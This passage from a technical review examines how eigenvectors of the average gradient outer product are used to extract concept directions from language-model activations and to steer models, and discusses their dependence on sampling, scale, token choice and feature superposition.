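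Varying the strength of steering vectors with the input can also change the overall steering direction. Each block adds its result to a running total, so the steering vectors from different blocks accumulate, and the direction of their sum depends on their relative strengths. This may partly explain why random vectors worked so well with contextual strength, even beating RFM vectors with a fixed strength on Qwen2.5-7B. RFM vectors still led random ones by 12 to 22 points when both had contextual strength, so the choice of direction clearly mattered.

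### Choosing a direction for each input

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested changes of direction more directly in *IDEEA*. They collected activations from truthful and untruthful answers at selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. At each head, they sorted the truthful activations into two to six clusters, did the same for the untruthful ones, and paired the clusters so that the directions from untruthful to truthful were as similar as possible. For each new activation, one version of the method used the direction most closely aligned with that activation, and another used the direction belonging to the nearest cluster.

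Steering was scored on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by multiplying the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones. Averaged over six models, the version based on alignment raised this score by 34% relative to no steering, and a single difference of means raised it by 16%. Much of both gains came from the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, and without it they were about 20% and 6%. On Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the single difference of means did slightly better than the version based on alignment. Letting each input combine any truthful cluster with any untruthful one gave lower scores on all six models than using fixed pairs and the nearest cluster.

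This experiment used differences between cluster means as its directions, so it shows that one direction can be too few for a concept, but not how much an AGOP in particular loses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that also uses differences of means, links unreliable steering to the direction of activation differences rather than their strength. It covers 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each prompt, it takes the difference between the activations for an answer that shows the behavior and one that does not. The lengths of these differences varied about as much for behaviors that were easy to steer as for those that were hard. Their directions agreed much less for the hard ones, so they largely canceled when averaged. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average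 vector for the easiest behaviors and more than four times as long for the hardest. The evidence is correlational, and some of the disagreement may reflect the wording of the prompts rather than a change in how the model represents the behavior.

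## Dependence on the inputs sampled and on their scale

The AGOP is an average over a sample, so a direction's gradient energy depends on how often and how strongly the predictor responds to it. If the predictor has slope $g$ along a direction on a fraction $q$ of inputs and is flat along it on the rest, the direction's energy is $qg^2$. A slope of 10 on 0.1% of inputs gives an energy of 0.1, while a slope of 1 on every input gives an energy of 1. The rare slope would have to be about 32 to give the same energy.

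Small samples make this worse. In a random sample of 400 inputs, there is about a two in three chance that none is of the rare kind, in which case the direction's energy is zero. If one is, the energy is 0.25. Unequal frequencies can therefore make a direction vanish from the average, rather than just blend with others as it would if the regions were equally common.

*Active subspaces of airfoil shape parameterizations* (2017) treats the input distribution as a modeling choice with no general recipe, and notes that different choices give different active subspaces for the same function. In concept extraction, researchers choose the input distribution when they write the prompts. Usually about half of the prompts contain the concept, so it is well represented, but unusual forms of it may be missing.

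A narrow sample can also make a function look simpler than it is. For $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2$ with standard normal inputs, the energies of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 4 and 1. If every input has $x_1$ close to 1, the gradient is close to $(2, 1)$ everywhere and the AGOP has almost all its energy in one direction. *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) makes the same point about smooth functions in general. So when a concept's top eigenvector holds nearly all the energy, the concept may have a single direction, or the prompts may be very similar.

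### A network whose gradients and weights disagree

Rare inputs can also break the neural feature ansatz, which holds that a trained layer's matrix $W^\top W$ is proportional to a power of the network's AGOP. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *FACT*, another version of *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, constructed an example with the target

$$f(x) = \tau x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive number. Nearly all inputs equal $(1,1,0,0)$. A small fraction $p$ are drawn evenly from the 81 points whose four entries are each 0, 1 or 2. The gradient is $(\tau x_2, \tau x_1, x_4, x_3)$, which at the common input is $(\tau, \tau, 0, 0)$. The strong term has no slope there because $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both zero.

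With $\tau = 0.02$ and $p = 0.00001$, the true function's energy is about 0.0008 along $(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and about 0.00003 along $(0,0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. If all the inputs came from the 81 points, the second direction would have 2,500 times as much energy as the first.

The weights are larger for the stronger term. The network has one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, and it is trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Among networks of this kind that compute $f$ exactly, the one with the smallest weights has diagonal entries in $W^\top W$ of about 0.63 for $x_3$ and $x_4$ and about 0.05 for $x_1$ and $x_2$. These values do not depend on how often each input occurs, provided the network learns the strong term at all.

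Boix-Adsera and colleagues prove that, for any power of the AGOP and any threshold above zero, some choice of $\tau$, $p$ and weight decay keeps the cosine similarity between that power and $W^\top W$ below the threshold for every set of weights that minimizes the loss. Cosine similarity here treats each matrix as one long vector. They also trained a network with 10 hidden units for a million steps, using the values of $\tau$ and $p$ above. The cosine similarity with $W^\top W$ was below 0.068 for the AGOP and 0.994 for the matrix they propose instead.

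That matrix follows from the fact that the loss has no slope with respect to the weights once training has converged. Let $h_i$ be the layer's input on example $i$, $\ell_i$ the loss on that example, and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay. At convergence,

$$\lambda W + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial (Wh_i)}\,h_i^\top = 0$$

Now multiply on the left by $W^\top$. By the chain rule, $W^\top$ times the loss gradient at the layer's output is the loss gradient at its input, $\nabla_h \ell_i$. Rearranging gives the Features at Convergence Theorem, or FACT:

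$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n (\nabla_h \ell_i)\,h_i^\top$$

The AGOP multiplies the gradient of the output by itself, whereas this sum multiplies the gradient of the loss by the layer's input. In the example, the common input has zeros in its third and fourth entries, so it adds nothing to those columns of the sum, and all of the weight there must come from the rare inputs. Because weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, the network's errors on the rare inputs settle at the size where their combined effect on the weights balances the decay, which makes up for the inputs' rarity.

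The theorem holds only at convergence and with some weight decay. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained networks on small photographs, the correlation between the FACT matrix and $W^\top W$ was low for most of training and then rose sharply. Anyone who has the network can compute $W^\top W$ directly, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the weights than for finding them.

The AGOP in this example is accurate for the inputs sampled, since on almost every input, small changes to $x_3$ and $x_4$ alone have no effect on the output. But a researcher who used the top eigenvector to describe what the network had learned would leave out the network's strongest response.

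### How well the ansatz holds on ordinary data

Most data are less extreme. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. They then compared the first layer's $W^\top W$ with the square root of the AGOP and with the FACT matrix:

| Training data | Weight decay | Correlation with square root of AGOP | Correlation with FACT |
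|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.899 | 0.890 |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.722 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.001 | 0.793 | 0.830 |

The ansatz is therefore a fair approximation here, but clearly not exact. To explain why it usually works, Boix-Adsera and colleagues took kernel predictors whose kernel depends on the inner product of two inputs, and wrote the AGOP and a reweighted form of the FACT matrix as sums over pairs of training points. The two sums differ only in the weight each pair receives, and both weights are larger for pairs that are close together in the learned features. On modular addition, the weights were almost proportional, with an $R^2$ of 0.987. Across 120 tabular datasets, RFMs averaged 85.1% accuracy with the AGOP and 85.2% with FACT.

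*Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) gives a complementary explanation. By the chain rule, the AGOP at a layer's input is $W^\top K W$, where $K$ is the AGOP at the layer's output, before the nonlinearity. If $K$ were the identity, the AGOP would equal $W^\top W$. In trained networks $K$ is usually far from the identity, but it is aligned with the weights. On a test function of five relevant variables, the correlation between the AGOP and $W^\top W$ was 0.93. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers replaced $K$ with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors.

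They trace this alignment to gradient descent, whose early updates push both matrices in similar directions. The agreement develops in the part of the weights that training has changed. Large random starting weights can outweigh that part, leaving $W^\top W$ close to the identity even after training. They also built a dataset on which the early updates push the two matrices apart, so the agreement depends on the data as well as the training method.

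The power in the ansatz depends on the network's depth. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, studied linear networks with $L$ layers. Suppose the layers are balanced, so that each stretches its share of a given direction by the same factor $\sigma$. The first layer's $W^\top W$ then has the eigenvalue $\sigma^2$. The whole network stretches the direction by $\sigma^L$, so the AGOP has the eigenvalue $\sigma^{2L}$, and

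$$W^\top W = G^{1/L}$$

They proved that this holds throughout an idealized form of gradient descent if the layers start out balanced. If they don't, weight decay gradually balances them. The usual square root is therefore right for two linear layers, but five layers need a fifth root. Changing the power preserves the eigenvectors but changes how unequal their energies are. Energies of 100 and 1 become 10 and 1 under a square root, and about 2.5 and 1 under a fifth root. An RFM that used the fifth root would therefore weight its inputs much more evenly.

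Tansley and colleagues also give a nonlinear counterexample without any rare inputs. A network with two hidden units can compute $\max(x_1, 0) + \max(x_2, 0)$ with $W^\top W$ equal to the identity. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, the AGOP is

$$G = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and no power of it is proportional to the identity. Now add a third hidden unit that receives $x_1 + x_2$ but has an output weight of zero. The function stays the same, but $W^\top W$ becomes exactly $4G$ and the ansatz holds. Whether it holds can therefore depend on weights that have no effect on the output.

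### Changing the units

Rescaling the inputs also changes the AGOP. For $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2$, the top eigenvector lies along $x_1$, with an energy of 4. Replacing $x_2$ with $z_2 = x_2/3$ turns the function into $x_1^2 + 3z_2$. The energy along the second coordinate then rises from 1 to 9, and the top eigenvector switches to that coordinate. In general, dividing a coordinate by $c$ multiplies its energy by $c^2$. *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* warns that active subspaces depend on scale. It rescales each of its five inputs to run from −1 to 1, after taking the logarithm of one that varies over several orders of magnitude.

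Changing an input's units affects steering even when it doesn't affect detection. For example, the average gradient outer product of $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ has its top eigenvector along $(3, 1)$. If we replace $x_2$ with $z_2 = x_2/10$, the top eigenvector lies along $(3, 10)$. The projection onto it, $3x_1 + 10z_2$, still equals $3x_1 + x_2$, so a detector ranks inputs the same way. But a steering step along $(3, 10)$ in the new coordinates is a step along $(3, 100)$ in the old ones, which is almost entirely in $x_2$.

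Unlike physical inputs, the entries of a hidden activation have no familiar units or ranges. In a simple network, a researcher can multiply one hidden entry by 10 and divide the weights that act on it by 10 without changing the output, but the output's slope along that entry becomes a tenth of what it was. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) finds that rescalings that leave a network's function unchanged can change which weights appear most important when ranked by the size of their gradients. These rescalings don't change gradients with respect to the network's original input, so they can affect an AGOP at a hidden layer but not one over the pixels of an image.

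Researchers can standardize activations by dividing each entry by its standard deviation. For a linear probe with independent inputs, each entry's energy then equals the variance it contributes to the output, which is a reasonable measure of importance. But standardizing also enlarges entries that are mostly noise. For a kernel probe, standardizing changes the fit as well as the slopes, because the kernel depends on distances between activations.

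Another option is to scale each whole activation to length one, as Davarmanesh and colleagues did in their experiment with three times as many prompts. This removes any information in the activation's length. The scale of activations also seems to differ widely between models. Davarmanesh and colleagues multiplied vectors of length one by steering coefficients of 0.55 to 1 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 15 to 21 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

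### Directions in which the data do not vary

When every activation has length one, the data contain no information about how the output should change as an activation gets longer. The predictor still has a slope in this radial direction, but something other than the data determines it.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) illustrates this with a bank that scores loan applicants. Its logistic regression has a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so the discrimination is visible in its gradient. The bank then adds taxes paid as an input. Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision, but the gradient becomes $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$. The top eigenvector of the AGOP now has almost no component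 along gender.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version. If the data lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, then for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on the data but almost arbitrary gradients. Only the gradient components along the surface have to match those of the original classifier.

Even if nobody designed the model to hide anything, the data don't determine these slopes, which depend on the regularizer or the starting weights. Suppose the score should rise by 0.1 for each unit of income. A weak ridge penalty, which acts on squared weights, gives weights of about 0.086 on income and 0.034 on taxes. A weak penalty on the weights' absolute values gives 0.1 and 0. Both models make nearly the same predictions, but their gradients point in different directions.

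The kernel probes used in concept extraction have zero slope in any direction along which the training activations don't vary. This holds in the first round and every later one, because the gradient at a training point is a weighted sum of the differences between that point and the other training points. Zero energy in such a direction is therefore a result of the method, and the language model may still use the direction on other prompts.

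Directions in which the data vary only slightly lose energy too. Ridge regression multiplies the slope along a direction with variance $s^2$ by about

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the ridge penalty. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a true slope of 1 in both directions, a direction with variance 1 keeps an energy of 0.98, and one with variance 0.0001 keeps about 0.0001. In the linear RFM, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, the whole sequence of matrices depends on the regularization and the noise level as well as on the data. Hsu and colleagues choose the penalty, the kernel width and the number of rounds by searching for the best predictor. That is a sensible way to get good predictions, but validation prompts that resemble the training prompts can't test slopes in directions where neither set varies.

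Neural networks often have large gradients in directions in which their training data do not vary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyzed networks whose training data lie on a flat subspace. Gradient descent changes each hidden unit's weights only by multiples of the data points, so the components of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keep their random starting values. If half of the hidden units are active and half of the dimensions are perpendicular to the subspace, the perpendicular component of the gradient has a length of at least 0.35 with high probability. A single small step off the subspace can also change the classification of many inputs, so these gradients do not simply cancel across inputs. A network's AGOP can therefore have high energy in directions in which the training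 data never vary.

Smaller starting weights or an explicit penalty on the weights reduce this effect. Adding noise to the training data also reduces it, according to *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022), but the noise can make the network less accurate when the data surface is curved.

Anders and colleagues propose projecting each gradient onto the directions in which the data vary nearby. A simpler version for an AGOP is to project the activations onto their leading principal components and compute the matrix there. A researcher can test whether the projection is needed by taking small random steps off the surface on which the data lie. If these steps change the output a lot, the AGOP contains slopes that the data did not determine. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proves that, for small noise, a model's gradients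 lie along this surface to the same degree that the model is robust to noise off it.

### Which token supplies the activations

A prompt gives a separate activation at every token, so choosing a token also means choosing which distribution of activations to average over. In the steering tests by Davarmanesh and colleagues, the concepts fell into five classes, and the best of the four formatting tokens depended on the class. The four were the markers that open and close the header of the assistant's turn, the word "assistant" between them, and the newline after them. With RFM vectors and labels of 0 and 1, the steering scores, in percent, were:

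| Token | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Newline | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

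With the opening marker, steering works slightly better for fears than for moods. A researcher who used only the closing marker, as Beaglehole's team did, might conclude that the model has clear directions for moods but hardly any for fears.

The last row uses, at each layer, the token with the highest attention to the concept prefix in any single prompt. Testing every way to choose one of four tokens at each of 32 layers would mean testing $4^{32}$ combinations. When the researchers instead chose the token with the highest attention averaged over the prompts, the average score fell from 78.2% to 73.1%, and the score for love of a place fell from 77.9% to 52.7%.

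Choosing tokens by attention also helped simpler methods. The score for the difference of class means rose to 74.4%, within 4 points of the RFM, and the score for logistic regression rose to 69.7%. The RFM scored 29 points higher with these tokens than with the closing marker. The scores measure steered text, so they don't show whether a poor token gives an unrelated vector or a noisy version of the right one. Comparing the angles between the vectors would help distinguish these two cases.

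### Checking whether the directions are stable

The simplest check is to repeat the extraction on different prompts and compare the results. The researcher should refit the probe each time, because averaging the same probe's gradients over new prompts misses the variation that comes from fitting the probe. Drawing subsets without repeats is also better than using the standard bootstrap, which samples with replacement, because repeated training examples hurt Pasternak's RFMs.

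Single vectors are compared by the absolute value of the cosine between them, since the sign of each is arbitrary. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, although the vectors are 73 degrees apart.

Comparing the subspaces spanned by several eigenvectors is better than comparing the eigenvectors one by one. If two directions have energies of 1.00 and 0.98, a slightly different sample can reverse their order. The top eigenvectors from the two samples are then perpendicular, even though the top two from each sample span the same plane. If the columns of $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the eigenvectors from the two samples, the singular values of $V_1^\top V_2$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. If all the angles are small, the subspaces are nearly the same.

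Eigenvectors are more stable when the gaps between eigenvalues are larger. If a function has only one relevant direction, one gradient is enough to find it, as *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) points out, provided that gradient isn't zero. For other functions, the sine of the angular error is roughly the error in the matrix divided by the gap. With a matrix error of 0.05, a gap of 0.5 gives an angular error of about 6 degrees, and a gap of 0.1 gives about 30. Constantine and Diaz therefore recommend keeping the eigenvectors above the largest gap instead of fixing their number in advance.

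*A Probabilistic Subspace Bound with Application to Active Subspaces* (2018) derives how many samples are enough to keep the largest principal angle below a chosen limit. The number depends on the eigenvalues and on the largest gradient at any input, which users rarely know. The paper also suggests importance sampling, drawing some inputs more often than they naturally occur and giving them less weight in the average. Suppose the rare inputs with a slope of 10 make up half of the sample instead of 0.1%. Giving each a weight of 0.002 keeps the expected energy at 0.1 and makes the estimate much steadier. Without the weights, the expected energy would be 50, the value for a population in which half the inputs have that slope.

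Resampling can't reveal a bias that all the prompts share. If every prompt uses the same template and the same token, every subset will too, and the vectors extracted from those subsets may agree closely for that reason. A stronger check is to extract the vector again from another domain, such as fiction instead of general statements, or with another token or scaling, and compare the principal angles. Small angles would show that the vector doesn't depend much on those choices, but a detector's accuracy on changed data has to be tested separately.

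Rare inputs need a separate check. A researcher can collect some deliberately, compute the predictor's gradient $g$ at each, and measure the share of its squared length outside the subspace spanned by the kept eigenvectors:

$$\frac{\|g - VV^\top g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

Here the columns of $V$ are the kept eigenvectors. If this share is close to 1, the predictor's response to that input depends mostly on directions that the concept vectors leave out. But a probe trained without such inputs may not have learned the response, so the researcher should include some in the training data before relying on a low share.

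## Features stored in superposition

An AGOP can be stable from sample to sample and still have eigenvectors that match none of the network's features. It is a symmetric $d \times d$ matrix, so it has at most $d$ independent eigenvectors, all perpendicular to one another. A network may represent far more than $d$ features, such as "this text is in French" or "the speaker is angry", and then their directions can't all be perpendicular. Researchers use the term "superposition" for storing more features than there are dimensions.

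Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it with small networks that compress a list $x$ of feature values into $m$ numbers and then rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the ReLU, the network kept only the $m$ most important features, much as PCA would. With it, the network still kept only the top $m$ when features were always active, but stored more than $m$ along overlapping directions when they were rarely active.

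When features overlap, an active feature makes the others look slightly active too, which is called interference. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a negative $b$ followed by the ReLU removes small amounts of interference, so storing the extra features can be worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks.

### Eigenvectors of overlapping features

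Take a predictor with two outputs, $u_1 \cdot x$ and $u_2 \cdot x$, where $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = (1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ are 60 degrees apart. Its AGOP is

$$G = u_1u_1^\top + u_2u_2^\top = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & \sqrt{3} \\ \sqrt{3} & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The top eigenvector lies halfway between the two features, 30 degrees from each. The second points along the difference between them, 60 degrees from each, so neither eigenvector matches a feature.

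The features blend more when their energies are closer. If $u_1$ has an energy of 4 and $u_2$ an energy of 1, the top eigenvector is only 7 degrees from $u_1$, so it nearly recovers the stronger feature. But the second eigenvector has to be perpendicular to the first, which puts it 37 degrees from the weaker feature, $u_2$.

When two features have equal energies, even a slight overlap makes the top eigenvector an equal blend of both. For example, two features with a cosine of 0.1 are 84 degrees apart, and the top eigenvector is 42 degrees from each. If their energies were 1 and 0.5, it would be about 6 degrees from the stronger one. A layer with thousands of nearly perpendicular features could therefore have badly mixed eigenvectors if many features have similar energies.

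Now take three outputs whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. Their AGOP is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every direction in the plane is an eigenvector, so a basis that includes one of the features fits no better than any other. The matrix also doesn't determine the number of features. Two perpendicular features with an energy of 1.5 each would give the same matrix, as would five features spaced 72 degrees apart with an energy of 0.6 each.

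The same sums appear in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The slope of output $i$ with respect to $h$ is $W_i$ when its ReLU is active and zero otherwise. If $q_i$ is the share of inputs on which it is active, the AGOP of the reconstruction step is

$$G = \sum_i q_i\, W_i W_i^\top$$

### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested how well gradient-based eigenvectors work as a complete set of features. They considered two possibilities. A layer might store more features than it has dimensions, or it might have no more features than dimensions but store them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. The second possibility is simpler, so they built a method that assumes it:

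1. Rotate each layer's activations onto their principal components, drop the components with almost no variance, and rescale the others to have a variance of 1.
2. Starting near the output and working backward, compute the Jacobian from each layer to the next at every data point, and stack these Jacobians into one tall matrix.
3. Rotate the layer onto the right singular vectors of the stack, drop those with almost no effect on the next layer, and scale the others by their singular values.

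The right singular vectors of the stack are the eigenvectors of the sum of $J^\top J$ over the data, so they are also the eigenvectors of an AGOP, in rescaled coordinates, for the map from one layer to the next. Bushnaq and colleagues then measured how strongly each direction affected each direction in the next layer. They hoped to find few strong connections, because a network with sparse connections is easier to break into parts.

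The method worked well on small image classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 units, trained on CIFAR-10. Just 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 points of the original. In every layer, the method also found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several. The direction in the final layer scored 0.932 when used alone as a classifier, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.946 for the whole network. Moving each image to the average position of its true category along this direction raised the network's overall accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

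Across five small transformers trained on modular addition, PCA kept about 14 directions in the middle layer that seemed to have no effect on the output, while the gradient-based basis kept three such directions. But the gradient-based basis was no better than PCA at isolating the separate frequencies that the networks use to add. It needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the feedforward layer in only three.

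The method failed on GPT-2 Small. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and position explained about 97% of their variance, but PCA found similar directions. Most of the others had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, and then to surnames beginning with H, but neither description fitted the text that activated it only moderately. The researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the connections without much damage in either basis, and they found no separate modules.

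Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that the method failed because language models have more features than dimensions, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. They computed the GPT-2 Jacobians on only 500 text sequences. On a much smaller language model, where they used more data, the basis gave consistently sparser connections than PCA in the attention and feedforward layers. However, they judged that more data would not have improved the GPT-2 result enough to be useful. Averaging would also blend directions that matter only in some contexts, with or without superposition.

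### Sensitivity along features and along mixtures

In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a more direct test, in the same work where they found activation plateaus in six language models. A network that computes with overlapping features has to stop interference from building up. In theory, it can do this by responding more strongly to a change along a feature's own direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of features.

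They took activations from an early layer, usually layer 2, and rotated them toward a chosen direction without changing their length. They then measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer had moved and recorded the smallest rotation at which this distance crossed a threshold, using the median over 30 short pieces of web text. For each pair of directions, they repeated the measurement along each one and along a range of mixtures of the two.

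They modeled the response to a change $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\left(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p\right)$$

where the $f_i$ are directions of length one, $w_i$ is the sensitivity to each, and $F$ is some function of a single number. The exponent $p$ describes how the network treats mixtures. Suppose two perpendicular directions are equally sensitive and a change of size 1 along either one just reaches the threshold. An even mixture of size $s$ has a component of $s/\sqrt{2}$ along each, so it reaches the threshold when $2(s/\sqrt{2})^p = 1$, or $s = 2^{1/2 - 1/p}$.

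| Exponent $p$ | Size of even mixture needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| 3.4 | 1.15 |
| Infinite | 1.41 |

When $p = 2$, the sum becomes a quadratic form:

$$\sum_i w_i\,(f_i \cdot v)^2 = v^\top A v, \qquad A = \sum_i w_i f_i f_i^\top$$

The matrix $A$ has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, so it can't make more than $d$ feature directions stand out from the directions around them. Even two perpendicular features can't both stand out. If their sensitivities are 4 and 1, an even mixture of them has a sensitivity of 2.5, which is higher than the weaker feature's. If both sensitivities are 1, every mixture also has a sensitivity of 1, so neither feature stands out.

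An AGOP of the map from this layer to a later one has the same form as $A$. A small step of length $\epsilon$ along $v$ moves the output by about $\epsilon J(x)v$. Averaged over inputs, the squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon J(x)v\|^2\right] = \epsilon^2\, v^\top G v$$

For small enough steps, the mean squared response of any smooth network is a quadratic form, no matter how the network stores its features. An exponent above 2 can appear only when the steps are large enough for the response to become nonlinear. So if a network favors features over mixtures in this way, estimating the AGOP more accurately would not reveal it.

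The main measurements come from Gemma-2-9B. The contrastive directions were differences in mean activation between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They covered 14 concepts (such as honesty and refusal), 10 human languages and 9 programming languages. The sparse autoencoder directions came from a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The MELBO method supplied directions that maximize the change at a later layer.

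| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences between activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The random differences are the strictest control because they were built in the same way as the contrastive directions, but from unrelated prompts. The exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2 as the contrastive directions were rotated toward random ones. The contrastive result also held in Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi models. The mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all the models, layers, thresholds and ways of measuring the response.

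The effect is consistent but small. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure direction to reach the threshold. The exponent for a model's true features may be higher, since the contrastive directions probably match them imperfectly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in a toy network with 1,024 neurons and 4 to 16 times as many known features. The true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. But the toy network had fixed random weights, with only two overall scaling factors tuned to the task, so its exponents are weak evidence about those of a trained language model.

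They also point out that the plateaus might arise because the network has learned to be robust, or to push activations back toward the region where real ones lie, rather than because it corrects interference. A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary work, they searched for directions that maximize $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

None of the six types of direction tested was an eigenvector of an AGOP. Like AGOP eigenvectors, principal components are perpendicular to one another, and they gave an exponent of about 2, but PCA ignores their effect on the output. MELBO chooses directions by their effect on the output, though it uses finite changes rather than gradients, and the interval for its exponent almost reaches 2. Running the same test on the leading AGOP eigenvectors would show whether they behave more like features or mixtures.

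### Isolating one concept with labels

Concept extraction can use a separate matrix for each feature. In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart, suppose that exactly one is active at a time, with a value of 1. The probe $f(h) = \max(u_1 \cdot h, 0)$ returns 1 for the first feature and 0 for the other two. Its gradient is $u_1$ when the first feature is active and zero otherwise, so the top eigenvector of its AGOP is $u_1$. Separate probes for the other two features recover $u_2$ and $u_3$ in the same way, so the directions are lost only when all three are combined in one matrix.

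Davarmanesh and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each of their 512 concepts. Nothing forced the vectors to be perpendicular, so they could have extracted more than 4,096 vectors from a layer with 4,096 entries. Each concept needs its own labels, though, so the method can't discover features that nobody has labeled. The direction that best predicts a label may also differ from the one along which the network stores the concept.

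The label also has to pick out a single feature. Suppose "harmful" covers both violence and fraud, which the network stores 60 degrees apart, and the probe responds to one feature on some prompts and to the other on the rest. The eigenvectors would blend the two features, as in the first example. A detector that uses both eigenvectors loses no information, because they span the same plane as the features. But steering along the top eigenvector would push toward both kinds of harm, and steering along the second would push toward one and away from the other.

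### What eigenvalues show about shared space

The matrix may describe how groups of features share space even when its eigenvectors don't match individual features. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studies the frame operator, $F = WW^\top = \sum_i W_iW_i^\top$, which is the AGOP of the toy reconstruction step without the weights $q_i$. Its example has five features of length one in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it.

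The eigenvalue of $F$ is 1.5 for the plane and 2 for the line. When features have length one and fill their space evenly, as they do here, the eigenvalue is the number of features per dimension. Three features share the plane's two dimensions, and two share the line. A list of the five feature vectors would not directly show that they form two groups that don't interfere with each other.

To measure how much room each feature has, Ivanov and colleagues use a quantity that Elhage and colleagues introduced:

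$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature's value is 1 if it is perpendicular to all others, 2/3 for each corner of the triangle, and 1/2 for heads and for tails. In this example the values add up to 3, the highest total possible in three dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues prove that whenever the total reaches its maximum, each feature lies within one eigenspace, a set of directions that all have the same eigenvalue. The two features 60 degrees apart have values of 0.8 each, so their total is 1.6 rather than the maximum of 2, and neither feature is an eigenvector.

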